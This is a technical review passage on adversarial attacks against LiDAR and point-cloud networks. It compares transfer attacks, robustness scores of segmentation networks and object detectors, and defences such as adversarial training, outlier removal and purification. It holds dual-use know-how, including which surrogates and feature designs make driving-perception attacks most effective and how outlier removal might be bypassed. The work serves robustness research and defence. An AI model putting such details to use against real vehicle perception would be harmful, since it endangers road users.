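| Attack | PointNet → PointNet++ | PointNet → DGCNN | PointNet++ → PointNet |
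|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, 2019 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| Momentum (MPG), 2019 | 93.2% | 94.7% | 97.5% |
| AdvPC | 30.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| AdvPC with scale and shear | 35.7% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| AOF with scale and shear | 58.6% | 30.0% | 7.6% |
| ITA with learned distortions | 54.6% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| MBDP, budget 0.18 | 46.1% | 46.2% | 27.5% |

These figures come from separate studies with different budgets, and ITA must produce a chosen wrong class, while any error counts as a success for the other attacks. Even so, MPG's lead is suspicious, because it is the simplest transfer method in the table and beats every later one by at least 34 percentage points on every pair. From PointNet++ to PointNet it reaches 97.5%, while AdvPC and AOF stay below 8%. Larger perturbations in MPG's 2019 test would explain this better than momentum alone.

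Another reason for doubt is that the later studies, by Zhang and colleagues in 2022 and by Liu and Hu, used Adam, which follows a running average of past gradients and so already includes a form of momentum. The 3D-Adv attack, run with Adam, transferred from PointNet to PointNet++ on only 5.3% of clouds. This shows that averaging gradients isn't enough to make an attack transfer. It doesn't prove that momentum is useless, because the attack's loss also penalises distance, which keeps the perturbation small.

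### Transfer between LiDAR segmentation networks

Mahima and colleagues made PGD perturbations on each of their six networks, with a budget of 0.09, and tested them on the other five. The table gives the robustness scores, where a lower score means more damage. Each column is a surrogate, each row is a target, and "own" marks the white-box result.

| Target | PointNet | PointNet++ | MinkUNet | Cylinder3D | PolarNet | SPVCNN |
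|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.600 (own) | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.946 |
| PointNet++ | 0.924 | 0.477 (own) | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| MinkUNet | 0.251 | 0.260 | 0.398 (own) | 0.440 | 0.346 | 0.485 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.328 | 0.409 | 0.502 | 0.292 (own) | 0.295 | 0.500 |
| PolarNet | 0.408 | 0.425 | 0.608 | 0.834 | 0.454 (own) | 0.595 |
| SPVCNN | 0.254 | 0.257 | 0.486 | 0.618 | 0.313 | 0.440 (own) |

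Perturbations computed on PointNet++ cut MinkUNet's score to 0.260, while those computed from MinkUNet's own gradients cut it only to 0.398. In eight of the 30 transfers, the surrogate's perturbations likewise lowered the target's score more than the target's own gradients did. The surrogate in all eight was PointNet, PointNet++ or PolarNet, and the target was MinkUNet, PolarNet or SPVCNN. The four networks that sort points into cells had an average score of 0.310 under PointNet's perturbations, compared with 0.396 under perturbations from their own gradients.

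The paper is inconsistent about which surrogates are best. They are PolarNet and PointNet++ in one passage, PointNet and PolarNet in another, and PointNet and PointNet++ in a recommendation for future attacks. In the matrix, PointNet was the best surrogate against MinkUNet, PolarNet and SPVCNN, and PolarNet was the best against Cylinder3D. Attacks made with PointNet did more damage to all four networks than those made with PointNet++.

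Transferred attacks barely affected the two point-based networks, whose scores stayed at or above 0.920. Mahima and colleagues again attribute this to the normalised coordinates, but attacks using the networks' own gradients reduced their scores to 0.600 and 0.477 at the same stated budget. Normalisation alone therefore can't make these networks immune, unless the white-box attack measured its budget in different units.

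### Why a target's own gradients can do worse

An ideal attacker with full access to a network could always do at least as well as one using a surrogate with the same budget, because it could apply the same perturbation. If the budgets really were equal, the PGD attacks on MinkUNet and SPVCNN were far from the worst case, and the white-box scores overstate how robust these networks are.

A difference in units would be a simple explanation. If the attack on PointNet applied its budget after dividing the coordinates by 50 m, PointNet's perturbations could be 50 times larger than MinkUNet's. This would also explain why perturbations made in metres hardly affect PointNet.

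The transfers between the point-based networks make this unlikely. PointNet++ still scored 0.924 on PointNet's perturbations, which it could hardly have done if they had moved the points by metres. MinkUNet would probably also have lost nearly all of its mIoU instead of keeping a quarter. The paper's remarks on normalisation also suggest that the shifts are measured in metres.

The reported Chamfer distances allow a rough check. They are given per unit of mIoU lost, so converting them requires the clean mIoU. If PointNet's clean mIoU is the 14.6% that Behley and colleagues measured, its PGD perturbation has a Chamfer distance of about 0.14. If MinkUNet and PolarNet have clean mIoUs of 0.6, their distances are about 0.10 and 0.14. PointNet's perturbations would then be somewhat larger than MinkUNet's, but far less than 50 times larger. These clean mIoUs are assumptions, and the check fails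 if PointNet's distances are in normalised units.

Smaller differences in size are still possible because the weight of the distance term is unreported. If it was lower for PointNet than for the other networks, PointNet's points could have moved further within the same limit.

Blocked gradients at the cell boundaries could explain why the attacks on MinkUNet and SPVCNN were weak, but not why PointNet's gradients work better. PolarNet also sorts points into cells, yet it was one of the best surrogates. Cylinder3D's gradients worked very well on Cylinder3D itself, but PolarNet still scored 0.834 when attacked with them.

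Shared weaknesses don't explain the pattern either, because perturbations don't transfer especially well between similar networks. MinkUNet and SPVCNN both run sparse convolutions on voxels, but perturbations made on one leave the other with a score of about 0.49. Perturbations made on PointNet, which doesn't use voxels, reduce each network's score to about 0.25. PointNet and PointNet++ are also related, yet perturbations made on one hardly affect the other.

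The pattern is easier to explain if PointNet's perturbations act partly as noise that harms any network that groups points into cells. With a budget of 9 cm and cells 5 cm wide, the random shifts that PGD starts with move about 98% of randomly placed points into a different cell. If a network averages the points in each cell, their shared gradients may then reduce some of this scatter, whereas PointNet's gradients take no account of cells and may leave neighbouring points more scattered. Similarly, on the handwritten digits, perturbations from a point network damaged a grid network, but not the reverse.

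This is still a conjecture. If it's right, random shifts of the same size should reduce MinkUNet's score to near 0.25. If they leave the score well above 0.40, PointNet's gradients must contain useful information about MinkUNet after all.

The reversal also appears in attacks that add or remove points. Injected points chosen and moved with PointNet++'s gradients lowered MinkUNet's score to 0.828, compared with 0.916 when the attack used MinkUNet's own gradients. When the attack deleted 9% of the points, all five surrogates lowered the score further than MinkUNet's own gradients did, to between 0.580 and 0.760 compared with 0.801. Deletion moves no points, so units and scattering cannot explain the reversal there. But these scores count every deleted point as an error, and Mahima and colleagues found that MinkUNet still labelled the remaining points almost as well as before. A surrogate can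 therefore lower the score more by deleting points from rare classes, without making MinkUNet mislabel any points.

### Testing momentum on LiDAR scans

The MI-FGSM scans that Mahima and colleagues made for their white-box tests could also be used to test transfer. For 500 scans, running each network on the scans made for the other five would need 15,000 forward passes and no new gradients.

A fair test of momentum would also need BIM run from the same clean start as MI-FGSM, with both attacks scaled to the same average displacement on each scan. It should include random shifts of that size, because scattering alone may cause much of the damage to voxel-based networks. If MI-FGSM beats BIM on most targets under these conditions, its steadier direction is probably responsible. If its advantage disappears, the 2019 results are more likely due to perturbation size than to momentum.

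## Measured damage to LiDAR networks

At 0.09 per coordinate, the largest budget that Mahima and colleagues tested, PGD reduced the mIoU of their six segmentation networks by an average of 56%. It is much less clear which kinds of network resist such attacks best. In their experiments, point-based networks were more robust than voxel-based ones, but a study of object detectors found nearly the opposite.

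### Six segmentation networks at five budgets

Mahima and colleagues tested six networks on 500 SemanticKITTI scans. They trained PointNet and PointNet++ on full 360-degree scans and downloaded trained weights for the other four. The table gives the robustness scores for all three attacks.

| Attack | Network | ε = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | PointNet | 0.932 | 0.868 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
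| FGSM | PointNet++ | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.894 |
| FGSM | MinkUNet | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.798 | 0.657 | 0.565 |
| FGSM | Cylinder3D | 0.931 | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.683 | 0.497 |
| FGSM | PolarNet | 0.994 | 0.897 | 0.709 | 0.603 | 0.545 |
| FGSM | SPVCNN | 0.981 | 0.951 | 0.801 | 0.703 | 0.589 |
| PGD | PointNet | 0.872 | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| PGD | PointNet++ | 0.948 | 0.880 | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.477 |
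| PGD | MinkUNet | 0.968 | 0.791 | 0.548 | 0.462 | 0.398 |
| PGD | Cylinder3D | 0.851 | 0.672 | 0.511 | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| PGD | PolarNet | 0.994 | 0.789 | 0.603 | 0.517 | 0.454 |
| PGD | SPVCNN | 0.974 | 0.856 | 0.652 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| MI-FGSM | PointNet | 0.848 | 0.748 | 0.652 | 0.601 | 0.559 |
| MI-FGSM | PointNet++ | 0.952 | 0.804 | 0.742 | 0.684 | 0.580 |
| MI-FGSM | MinkUNet | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.706 | 0.572 | 0.474 |
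| MI-FGSM | Cylinder3D | 0.812 | 0.690 | 0.562 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| MI-FGSM | PolarNet | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.749 | 0.599 | 0.511 |
| MI-FGSM | SPVCNN | 0.971 | 0.902 | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.481 |

Cylinder3D has the lowest score in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including every one with PGD or MI-FGSM. PointNet or PolarNet scores lower under FGSM at the three middle budgets.

The point-based networks lead less consistently. Under PGD at 0.01, PointNet lost 13% of its mIoU and PointNet++ 5%, while MinkUNet, PolarNet and SPVCNN each lost about 3% or less. Both point-based networks lead only at 0.05 and above. PointNet ranks fourth of the six networks, with an average score of 0.70 across all PGD and MI-FGSM tests. Much of its reputation for robustness comes from tests with FGSM, which Mahima and colleagues had weakened by allowing only non-negative shifts.

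Networks that sort points into cells keep high scores at first, then drop quickly as the attack budget grows. Points changing cells can't be the only cause, and the distance and direction of the shifts evidently matter too. If the budgets are in metres and MinkUNet used 5 cm cells, a 1 cm shift in every coordinate would move about 49% of the points into another cell, yet MinkUNet kept 97% of its mIoU under PGD at that budget. A 5 cm shift would move every point into another cell, but the score kept falling at larger budgets, from 0.548 at 0.05 to 0.398 at 0.09.

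Small differences in the table mean little because all 500 scans come from one driving sequence. At ten scans per second, they would cover only 50 seconds if consecutive. Mahima and colleagues attribute SPVCNN's relatively good scores to its combination of point and voxel features, but its average under PGD is 0.689, compared with 0.671 for PolarNet, and PolarNet is slightly ahead under MI-FGSM.

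### Does normalisation protect point-based networks?

Mahima and colleagues attribute the resistance of PointNet and PointNet++ mainly to code that normalises the coordinates, which they say reduces the impact of each shift. But normalisation shrinks the scene by the same factor as the shift. If the code divides by 50 m, a 9 cm shift becomes 0.0018 and a 12 cm kerb becomes 0.0024, so the shift is still three quarters of the height of the kerb. A network trained on rescaled scans has to learn from these smaller differences, so division alone does not protect it.

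A difference in budgets doesn't explain the advantage either. The attack most likely added its shifts in metres, before the rescaling, so the physical budget was the same for all six networks. If it had added them afterwards, the rescaling would have made the attack on the point-based networks far stronger.

The two point-based networks also behave too differently for their shared normalisation to fully explain their results. When Mahima and colleagues injected new points and let PGD shift them by up to 0.9, PointNet's score fell to 0.404, the lowest of the six, while PointNet++ still scored 0.806.

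Normalisation could still help indirectly. It might cancel the shared displacement in the modified FGSM, and it could also change the neighbourhoods PointNet++ uses. With a scale of 50 m, a grouping radius of 0.1 covers 5 m, so a shift of a few centimetres would rarely move a point into or out of a group. However, the network would capture small shapes poorly, which would lower the clean mIoU.

Low clean mIoU probably explains much of this result. A network that recognises only coarse patterns, such as flat ground below and vegetation above, has little fine detail for a centimetre-scale attack to disrupt. Mahima and colleagues don't tabulate the clean mIoU, but if PointNet started at the 14.6% that Behley and colleagues measured, PGD at 0.09 reduced it to 8.8%. A Cylinder3D that started at 60% would have 17.5% after losing 71% of its mIoU, which is more than PointNet had before the attack.

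The ranking therefore depends on the measure used. The point-based networks keep the largest share of their mIoU at 0.09, but they probably have the lowest mIoU both before and after the attack. Cylinder3D may not belong in last place either, because perturbations made on PointNet reduced MinkUNet and SPVCNN to about 0.25, below Cylinder3D's worst score of 0.292. Researchers could test the normalisation explanation by training the same network once on coordinates in metres and once on rescaled coordinates, checking that both versions have similar clean mIoU, and attacking them with the same physical budget.

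### Road, sidewalk and terrain

Mahima and colleagues also measured the IoU loss for 15 of the 19 classes. PGD reduced IoU most in the most common classes and in ground classes such as road, sidewalk and terrain. They suggest that an attacker who wants to hide vehicles may need a targeted attack, because the untargeted ones mainly affected common classes.

Road, sidewalk and terrain are both common and at ground level, so the result doesn't show which property makes them vulnerable. The loss gives common classes more weight, but vertical shifts could also make these flat, neighbouring surfaces look alike. If the ground classes were still damaged the most when the loss weighted every class equally, their geometry would be the more likely cause.

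Gkillas and colleagues found a very different pattern when they attacked the range images fed to LENet. On SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a university campus, the IoU for ground fell only from 0.812 to 0.748, while the IoU for cars fell from 0.787 to 0.417 and for trash from 0.422 to 0.016. The IoU for buildings and plants, which are also large surfaces, fell comparatively little.

One possible reason is that changing the range in a pixel barely alters the height of distant ground. Another is that SemanticPOSS has a single ground class, so a network can't lose IoU by confusing road with sidewalk or terrain. Merging those three classes in Mahima and colleagues' results would show how much of the loss on ground classes came from confusion among them, without a new attack.

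### Eight object detectors

In a 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues attacked eight LiDAR detectors, which draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They used 40 iterations and a per-point L2 budget of up to 10 cm, because larger shifts visibly deformed the objects. They measured mean average precision (mAP) under attack as a share of the clean mAP. The table shows the results of PGD at 10 cm on KITTI, first with each detector's own gradients and then with perturbations made on the point-based detector PointRCNN.

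| Detector | Representation | mAP kept, own gradients | mAP kept, PointRCNN's perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxel | 80.24% | 58.47% |
| Part-A² | Voxel | 75.11% | 52.59% |
| SECOND | Voxel | 70.80% | 49.77% |
| PDV | Voxel | 61.61% | 59.69% |
| PV-RCNN | Point-voxel | 49.80% | 50.65% |
| 3DSSD | Point | 19.07% | 55.52% |
| PointRCNN | Point | 14.44% | Same attack |
| PointPillars | Pillar | 7.28% | 81.29% |

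Four of the five voxel-based detectors did far better than the two point-based ones. The exception is PointPillars, whose voxels are vertical columns called pillars. PV-RCNN, which combines points and voxels, did worse than the purely voxel-based detectors, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the combination is the cause. For segmentation, however, Mahima and colleagues thought that the same combination made SPVCNN more robust. Each explanation fits its own study's results, but neither study tested its explanation by adding or removing the point branch of one network.

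Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that voxel-based detectors are inherently more robust, and the last column supports this warning. PointRCNN's perturbations damaged all four ordinary voxel-based detectors more than attacks made with the detectors' own gradients. Perturbations from a PointNet++ trained for segmentation did even more damage, except to Voxel-RCNN, where PointRCNN's were slightly more effective. The PointNet++ perturbations left SECOND with 48.09% of its mAP, Voxel-RCNN with 59.95% and Part-A² with 47.43%. These scores are still well above those of 3DSSD and PointRCNN, but the gap is much smaller.

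### When the gradient points the wrong way

The white-box scores for ordinary voxel-based detectors are stranger, because one attack raised mAP. Zhang and colleagues first ran PGD on SECOND while keeping every point in its original voxel. Changing the coordinates stored in the voxels had almost no effect, and SECOND kept 98.63% of its mAP at 10 cm. When they reassigned the moved points to voxels, SECOND kept 93.77% at 10 cm, but at 7 cm its mAP rose to 103.19% of the clean value.

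They then reversed the shifts, moving points in the direction that should lower the detector's loss. This reduced SECOND's mAP to 70.80%, the figure in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sorting the points again breaks up the adversarial pattern. That could explain why the ordinary attack was weak, but not why its opposite worked better. The effect also depended on voxel size:

| Voxel size | mAP kept, ordinary PGD | mAP kept, reversed PGD |
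|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 cm | 93.77% | 70.80% |
| 10 × 10 × 20 cm | 101.10% | 74.23% |
| 16 × 16 × 40 cm | 93.61% | 97.37% |
| 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 89.55% | 101.78% |

With the two larger voxel sizes, fewer points leave their voxels, and the ordinary gradient direction does more damage than the reversed one. SECOND stores the average coordinates of the points in each voxel, and the gradient doesn't account for points changing voxel. The pattern of occupied voxels affects detection much more than the average coordinates do, and with small voxels the shifts change this pattern in ways the gradient doesn't predict. Random 10 cm shifts would be a useful control, since they may do as much damage as the reversed gradient.

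The same experiments also compared momentum with PGD. At 10 cm with reversed shifts, SECOND kept 83.03% of its mAP under the one-step attack, 82.40% under the momentum attack and 70.80% under PGD. Forty steps with momentum therefore lowered mAP only slightly more than a single step did. Most of the segmentation networks that sort points into cells showed the same pattern, although PGD's random start may again account for some of its advantage.

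### What made PointPillars so vulnerable

Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness of PointPillars by changing one part of the network at a time. Varying the pillar width between 8 and 20 cm made little difference, and the detector never kept more than 7.53% of its mAP under PGD at 10 cm. Far more depended on the input features, which are each point's absolute coordinates, its intensity, and its distances from the pillar's centre and from the average position of the points in the pillar.

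| Features for each point | mAP kept at 5 cm | mAP kept at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and intensity only | 83.77% | 64.25% |
| With distance from the average position | 49.65% | 25.24% |
| With distance from the pillar's centre | 36.50% | 11.59% |
| With both distances | 32.86% | 7.28% |

Without the two distances, PointPillars was about as robust as an ordinary voxel-based detector. These distances are a few centimetres, so a 10 cm shift can change them completely while barely affecting an absolute coordinate of 30 m. They also give the gradient a direct route from each point to the prediction, which may make the attack more effective.

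This may help reconcile the two rankings. Cylinder3D, the weakest segmentation network, also computes features for each point before taking their maximum within a cell, so its encoder is more like PointPillars' than SECOND's. Whether a network is voxel-based would then matter less than what it stores in its voxels. PolarNet doesn't fit this idea well, because it pools learned point features in a similar way but lost less than Cylinder3D. Testing the idea would require retraining Cylinder3D with different point features, as Zhang and colleagues did with PointPillars.

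Several other differences make the rankings hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues used point-based detectors that they describe as state of the art, whereas PointNet and PointNet++ performed very poorly on driving scans in Behley and colleagues' tests. If the unit is metres, a budget of 0.09 per coordinate lets a point move up to 15.6 cm, compared with 10 cm in the detector study. Finally, a detector can miss a car entirely when the predicted box moves or its confidence drops, while a segmentation network may still label most of the car's points correctly.

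### Denser scans and a contrary ranking

Zhang and colleagues found that detectors were more robust on Waymo than on KITTI, which has sparser scans. Under PGD at 10 cm, PDV kept 84.37% of its mAP on Waymo and 61.61% on KITTI. They concluded that better point clouds make detectors more robust, but the datasets also differ in their scenes, sensors and amount of training data.

Chandorkar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about density and ranked the detectors differently. Their attack shifted coordinates to lower the detector's confidence, which is calculated from the class probability and the predicted overlap of the box. The table shows the detectors' losses in average precision for cars.

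| Detector | Representation | Loss on nuScenes | Loss on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxel | 65.5% | 91.0% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxel | 38.9% | 88.5% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillar | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillar | 10.0% | 9.4% |

Here the pillar-based detectors were more robust. PointPillars lost about 10% of its precision on cars, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it lost 93% of its mAP over three classes. The two voxel-based detectors were more vulnerable on Waymo than on nuScenes, although Waymo's scans are denser. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that dense point clouds give an attacker more detail to manipulate. The studies differed in their attacks, datasets and sets of detectors, so the contradiction doesn't prove either account of density wrong, but it shows that a detector's rank under PGD can't be treated as a general property of its architecture.

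### Repeating the detector attack

*LiDAR-SHIELD* repeats part of the detector study, using PGD with the same number and size of steps. It uses real scans from KITTI and scans from CARLA, a driving simulator.

| Dataset | Detector | mAP kept at 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SECOND | 90.91% | 83.10% | 65.48% |
| KITTI | PointPillars | 33.02% | 19.56% | 10.59% |
| CARLA | SECOND | 89.06% | 82.80% | 73.21% |
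| CARLA | PointPillars | 22.82% | 13.87% | 3.46% |

The KITTI results closely match those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that SECOND kept 91.95% at 5 cm and PointPillars 32.86%. This confirms the large difference between the two detectors under this attack. But Zhang and colleagues obtained their figure for SECOND only after reversing the shifts, as the ordinary direction had raised its mAP slightly. *LiDAR-SHIELD* describes an ordinary gradient attack without mentioning a reversal. Either its code reverses the shifts or it handles the voxels differently, so anyone repeating the test should check the direction of the step. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues had already reported the same 26.8% loss for SECOND at 10 cm on CARLA, so that result isn't a new replication.

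### Attacks on range images

For segmentation, *LiDAR-SHIELD* perturbs the range-view tensor, the numerical range image that the network takes as input, so the points never move freely in three dimensions. If the network also receives x, y and z for each pixel, changing only the range makes it inconsistent with those coordinates, and no scan could produce such an input.

On SemanticKITTI, the attack reduced LENet's mIoU from 64.7% to the following values.

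| Norm | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 50.1% (ε = 3) | 46.9% (ε = 6) | 41.7% (ε = 9) |
| L-infinity | 43.9% (ε = 0.1) | 38.3% (ε = 0.3) | 34.7% (ε = 0.5) |

LENet thus kept 64% of its clean mIoU at the largest L2 budget and 54% at the largest L-infinity budget. At an L2 budget of 6, the mIoU of two other range-view networks also fell, from 61.7% to 44.3% for CENet and from 60.8% to 44.1% for FIDNet. All three networks kept 72% or 73% of their clean mIoU at that budget, so this test gives no reason to prefer one over another.

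The budgets have no stated unit, and their norm is ambiguous. *LiDAR-SHIELD* defines the L2 limit over the whole array. Gkillas and colleagues published the same three L2 results for LENet in 2025, but they define ε as the largest change to each pixel. The array has 64 × 1,024 pixels, so a limit of 9 over the whole array, shared equally, lets each pixel change by about 0.035. A limit of 9 on each pixel would allow a change about 256 times as large.

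The results fit better if the L2 limit of 9 is shared across the whole array. A limit of 9 on each pixel would be 18 times as loose as the L-infinity limit of 0.5, yet the L2 attack did less damage. *LiDAR-SHIELD* also takes 40 steps of ε/40, and if it divides the gradient by the L2 norm of the whole array's gradient, those steps can't add up to more than ε over the whole array. Even then, the two limits aren't matched, since an L-infinity limit of 0.5 permits a total L2 norm of up to 128. The larger drop under L-infinity therefore doesn't show that this norm suits LiDAR attacks better.

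These results also don't show whether range-view networks are more robust than the six networks Mahima and colleagues tested, because the attacks had different limits. If the L-infinity budget is in metres, its largest value lets a point move 50 cm along the beam. If the network first divides the range by a constant, the physical shift is larger. Mahima and colleagues allowed at most 9 cm per coordinate, again assuming metres, but in all three directions.

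*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) uses no perturbation budget. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. As it does so, the gradient of a segmentation loss steers the model towards range images that the segmentation network labels badly. The attack generates a new scene rather than shifting the points of a recorded one, so there is no original point from which to measure a displacement.

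The paper compares the diffusion attack with FGSM and SegPGD, a PGD variant that reweights correctly and incorrectly classified pixels during the attack. It reports that the generated images are smoother, have no high-frequency artefacts and transfer better in some settings. It presents the diffusion attack as a complement to the two baselines, which seems right because a bounded attack measures how a network handles small errors in a real scan, while the diffusion attack is meant to generate realistic scenes that the network segments incorrectly. The paper also suggests training a surrogate network on noisy range images to make the gradients more reliable during the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise.

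### The results side by side

The table lists the largest budget and the strongest reported effect of each bounded attack. "Kept" means the share of clean mIoU for segmentation, or clean mAP for detection, that remains under attack. The table omits Chandorkar and colleagues' attack because it belongs to a different family.

| Study | Task and data | What the attack changes | Norm | Unit | Budget | Result |
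|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahima and colleagues | Segmentation, SemanticKITTI | Coordinates of points | Per-coordinate | Not stated, probably metres | 0.09 | PGD: Cylinder3D kept 29%, PointNet 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Detection, KITTI | Coordinates of points | Per-point L2 | Centimetres | 10 | PGD: PointPillars kept 7%, Voxel-RCNN 80% |
| *LiDAR-SHIELD* | Detection, KITTI | Coordinates of points | Per-point L2 | Centimetres | 10 | PGD: PointPillars kept 11%, SECOND 65% |
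| *LiDAR-SHIELD* | Detection, CARLA | Coordinates of points | Per-point L2 | Centimetres | 10 | PGD: PointPillars kept 3%, SECOND 73% |
| *LiDAR-SHIELD* | Segmentation, SemanticKITTI | Range-view tensor | L2, probably over the whole tensor | Not stated | 9 | PGD: LENet fell from 64.7% to 41.7% mIoU |
| *LiDAR-SHIELD* | Segmentation, SemanticKITTI | Range-view tensor | L-infinity | Not stated | 0.5 | PGD: LENet fell from 64.7% to 34.7% mIoU |
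| Gkillas and colleagues | Segmentation, SemanticPOSS | Range image | L2, described as per pixel | Not stated | 9 | PGD: LENet fell from 52.7% to 34.4% mIoU |
| *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* | Segmentation of range images | Generates a new range image | None | None | No limit on distance | More labelling errors, with better transfer than FGSM and SegPGD in some settings |

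## Defences, and how to tell that an attack was too weak

A network that keeps most of its mIoU under attack may be robust, or the attack may have failed to find the harmful perturbations. Defences make these cases harder to tell apart because many of them disturb the gradient the attack uses. Researchers have tried three main defences against moved points: running the attack during training, discarding outlying points, and cleaning the scan before it enters the network. Most of the evidence comes from tests on single objects and object detectors, and several of these tests used attacks that did not account for the defence.

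### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. At each training step, the program computes a perturbation against the current network, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered scan:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{\text{scans}}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(p+\delta,\; r),\; y\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A 40-step attack adds 40 forward and backward passes to each training step, so training takes about 41 times as long. One-step attacks need far less computation, but a network can learn to resist them and still fail against attacks with more steps.

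In their 2019 study of single objects, Liu and colleagues trained PointNet from scratch, averaging the loss on each clean batch with the loss on the same batch after a one-step whole-cloud attack. They also tested two defences that discard points. The table gives the share of clouds that PointNet misclassified in the 16-class subset of ModelNet40.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Removal of influential points |
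|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Whole-cloud L2, one step | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole-cloud L2, ten steps | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Per-point L2, one step | 14.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| Per-point L2, ten steps | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| Saliency attack on at most ten points | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Adversarial training cut the success of the one-step attack used in training by more than four fifths. It only halved the success of the ten-step version and barely affected the ten-step per-point attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that the protection carries over poorly to perturbations with a different distribution. Larger perturbations are unlikely to be the reason, because both ten-step attacks moved the points less than the one-step attack did on the undefended network.

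In their detector study, Zhang and colleagues also trained on one-step attacks to save time. They used a budget of 5 cm in training and tested the detectors with PGD at 10 cm. The table shows mAP for six of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64% | 49.30% | 65.62% | 84.99% |
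| PDV | 75.91% | 46.77% | 71.65% | 87.61% |
| Part-A² | 74.85% | 56.22% | 72.68% | 83.29% |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03% | 35.37% | 73.31% | 60.53% |
| PointPillars | 67.22% | 4.90% | 64.69% | 47.16% |
| PointRCNN | 72.62% | 10.49% | 70.94% | 38.36% |

After adversarial training, SECOND, PDV and Part-A² scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. Robustness alone can't explain this result, because a detector unaffected by the perturbation would score the same on both.

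One possible explanation is that a detector trained on one-step shifts learns to infer where the boxes are from the shifts, since the attack computes them from the true boxes. All three detectors are voxel-based, and Zhang and colleagues had reversed the shifts for such detectors, which would make the shifts point in a direction that helps detection. Computing the test shifts from each detector's own predictions instead of the true boxes would show whether this happened.

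Zhang and colleagues also propose balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which gives more weight to whichever of the clean and attacked losses is currently higher. With BAFT, PDV reached 74.34% on clean scans and 76.61% on attacked ones, so the anomaly of scoring higher under attack shrank but remained. Adding the two losses without this weighting gave 73.59% and 72.48%. This attacked score is lower than BAFT's but more believable, because it is below the clean score.

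### Removing points that stick out

Outlier removal needs no retraining. Liu and colleagues compute each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, then the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud. They discard every point whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the averages followed a normal distribution, this would discard about 16% of the points even on a clean object, which may be why outlier removal reduced accuracy on clean clouds more than the other defences did.

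Even so, it was the best defence against four of the five attacks in the table. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PointNet's max pooling, which leaves many points without a gradient, so the attack does not move them. When the defence discards some of the moved points, PointNet can classify the object from these unmoved points instead. The same explanation applies to the defence in the last column of the table, which discards the 100 points with the largest gradients.

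If this explanation is right, an attacker might beat both defences by discarding the outliers before computing each gradient. This would expose the hidden points, so the attacker could move them too. Liu and colleagues describe no such attack, but in *The art of defense*, Zhang and colleagues mention one called JGBA, which another group designed to defeat outlier removal.

The rule also works poorly on driving scans, because its single threshold would discard many of the widely spaced distant points but could miss a shift of several centimetres in a point close to the car. In the detector study, Zhang and colleagues tried a version that divides the scan into 20 clusters and discards outliers within each. Under PGD at 10 cm, the detectors kept an average of 47.75% of their clean mAP with this defence and 47.29% without it. SECOND kept less with the defence (64.76%) than without it (70.80%).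 In segmentation, every discarded point also still needs a label, which the software would have to copy from nearby points.

### Purification

A purifier tries to undo the perturbation before the network reads the scan. Gkillas and colleagues built one for range-view segmentation, called DU-AP (Deep Unrolled Adversarial Purification). Given a perturbed range image $Y_n$, it looks for a cleaned image $Y_r$ that solves

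$$\min_{Y_r}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Y_n - Y_r\rVert^2 + \lambda R(Y_r) + \mu \lVert \nabla_h Y_r\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the cleaned image close to the received one. The second is a learned penalty that favours the typical structure of range images, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring pixels. An ordinary solver alternates many times between a gradient step on the first and third terms and a denoising step for the second. DU-AP does this exactly five times, with a small convolutional network as the denoiser, so the whole procedure can be trained as a five-layer network.

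DU-AP has about 50,000 parameters, while the segmentation network LENet has 4 million. Gkillas and colleagues compared DU-AP with adversarial retraining and with ATOP, a purifier from image research that has 5 million parameters. The table gives LENet's IoU under their range-image attack.

| Defence | SemanticKITTI, ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 9 | SemanticPOSS, ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
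| None | 0.501 | 0.469 | 0.417 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.344 |
| Adversarial retraining | 0.564 | 0.557 | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.432 |
| ATOP | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.561 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.438 |
| DU-AP | 0.609 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.451 |

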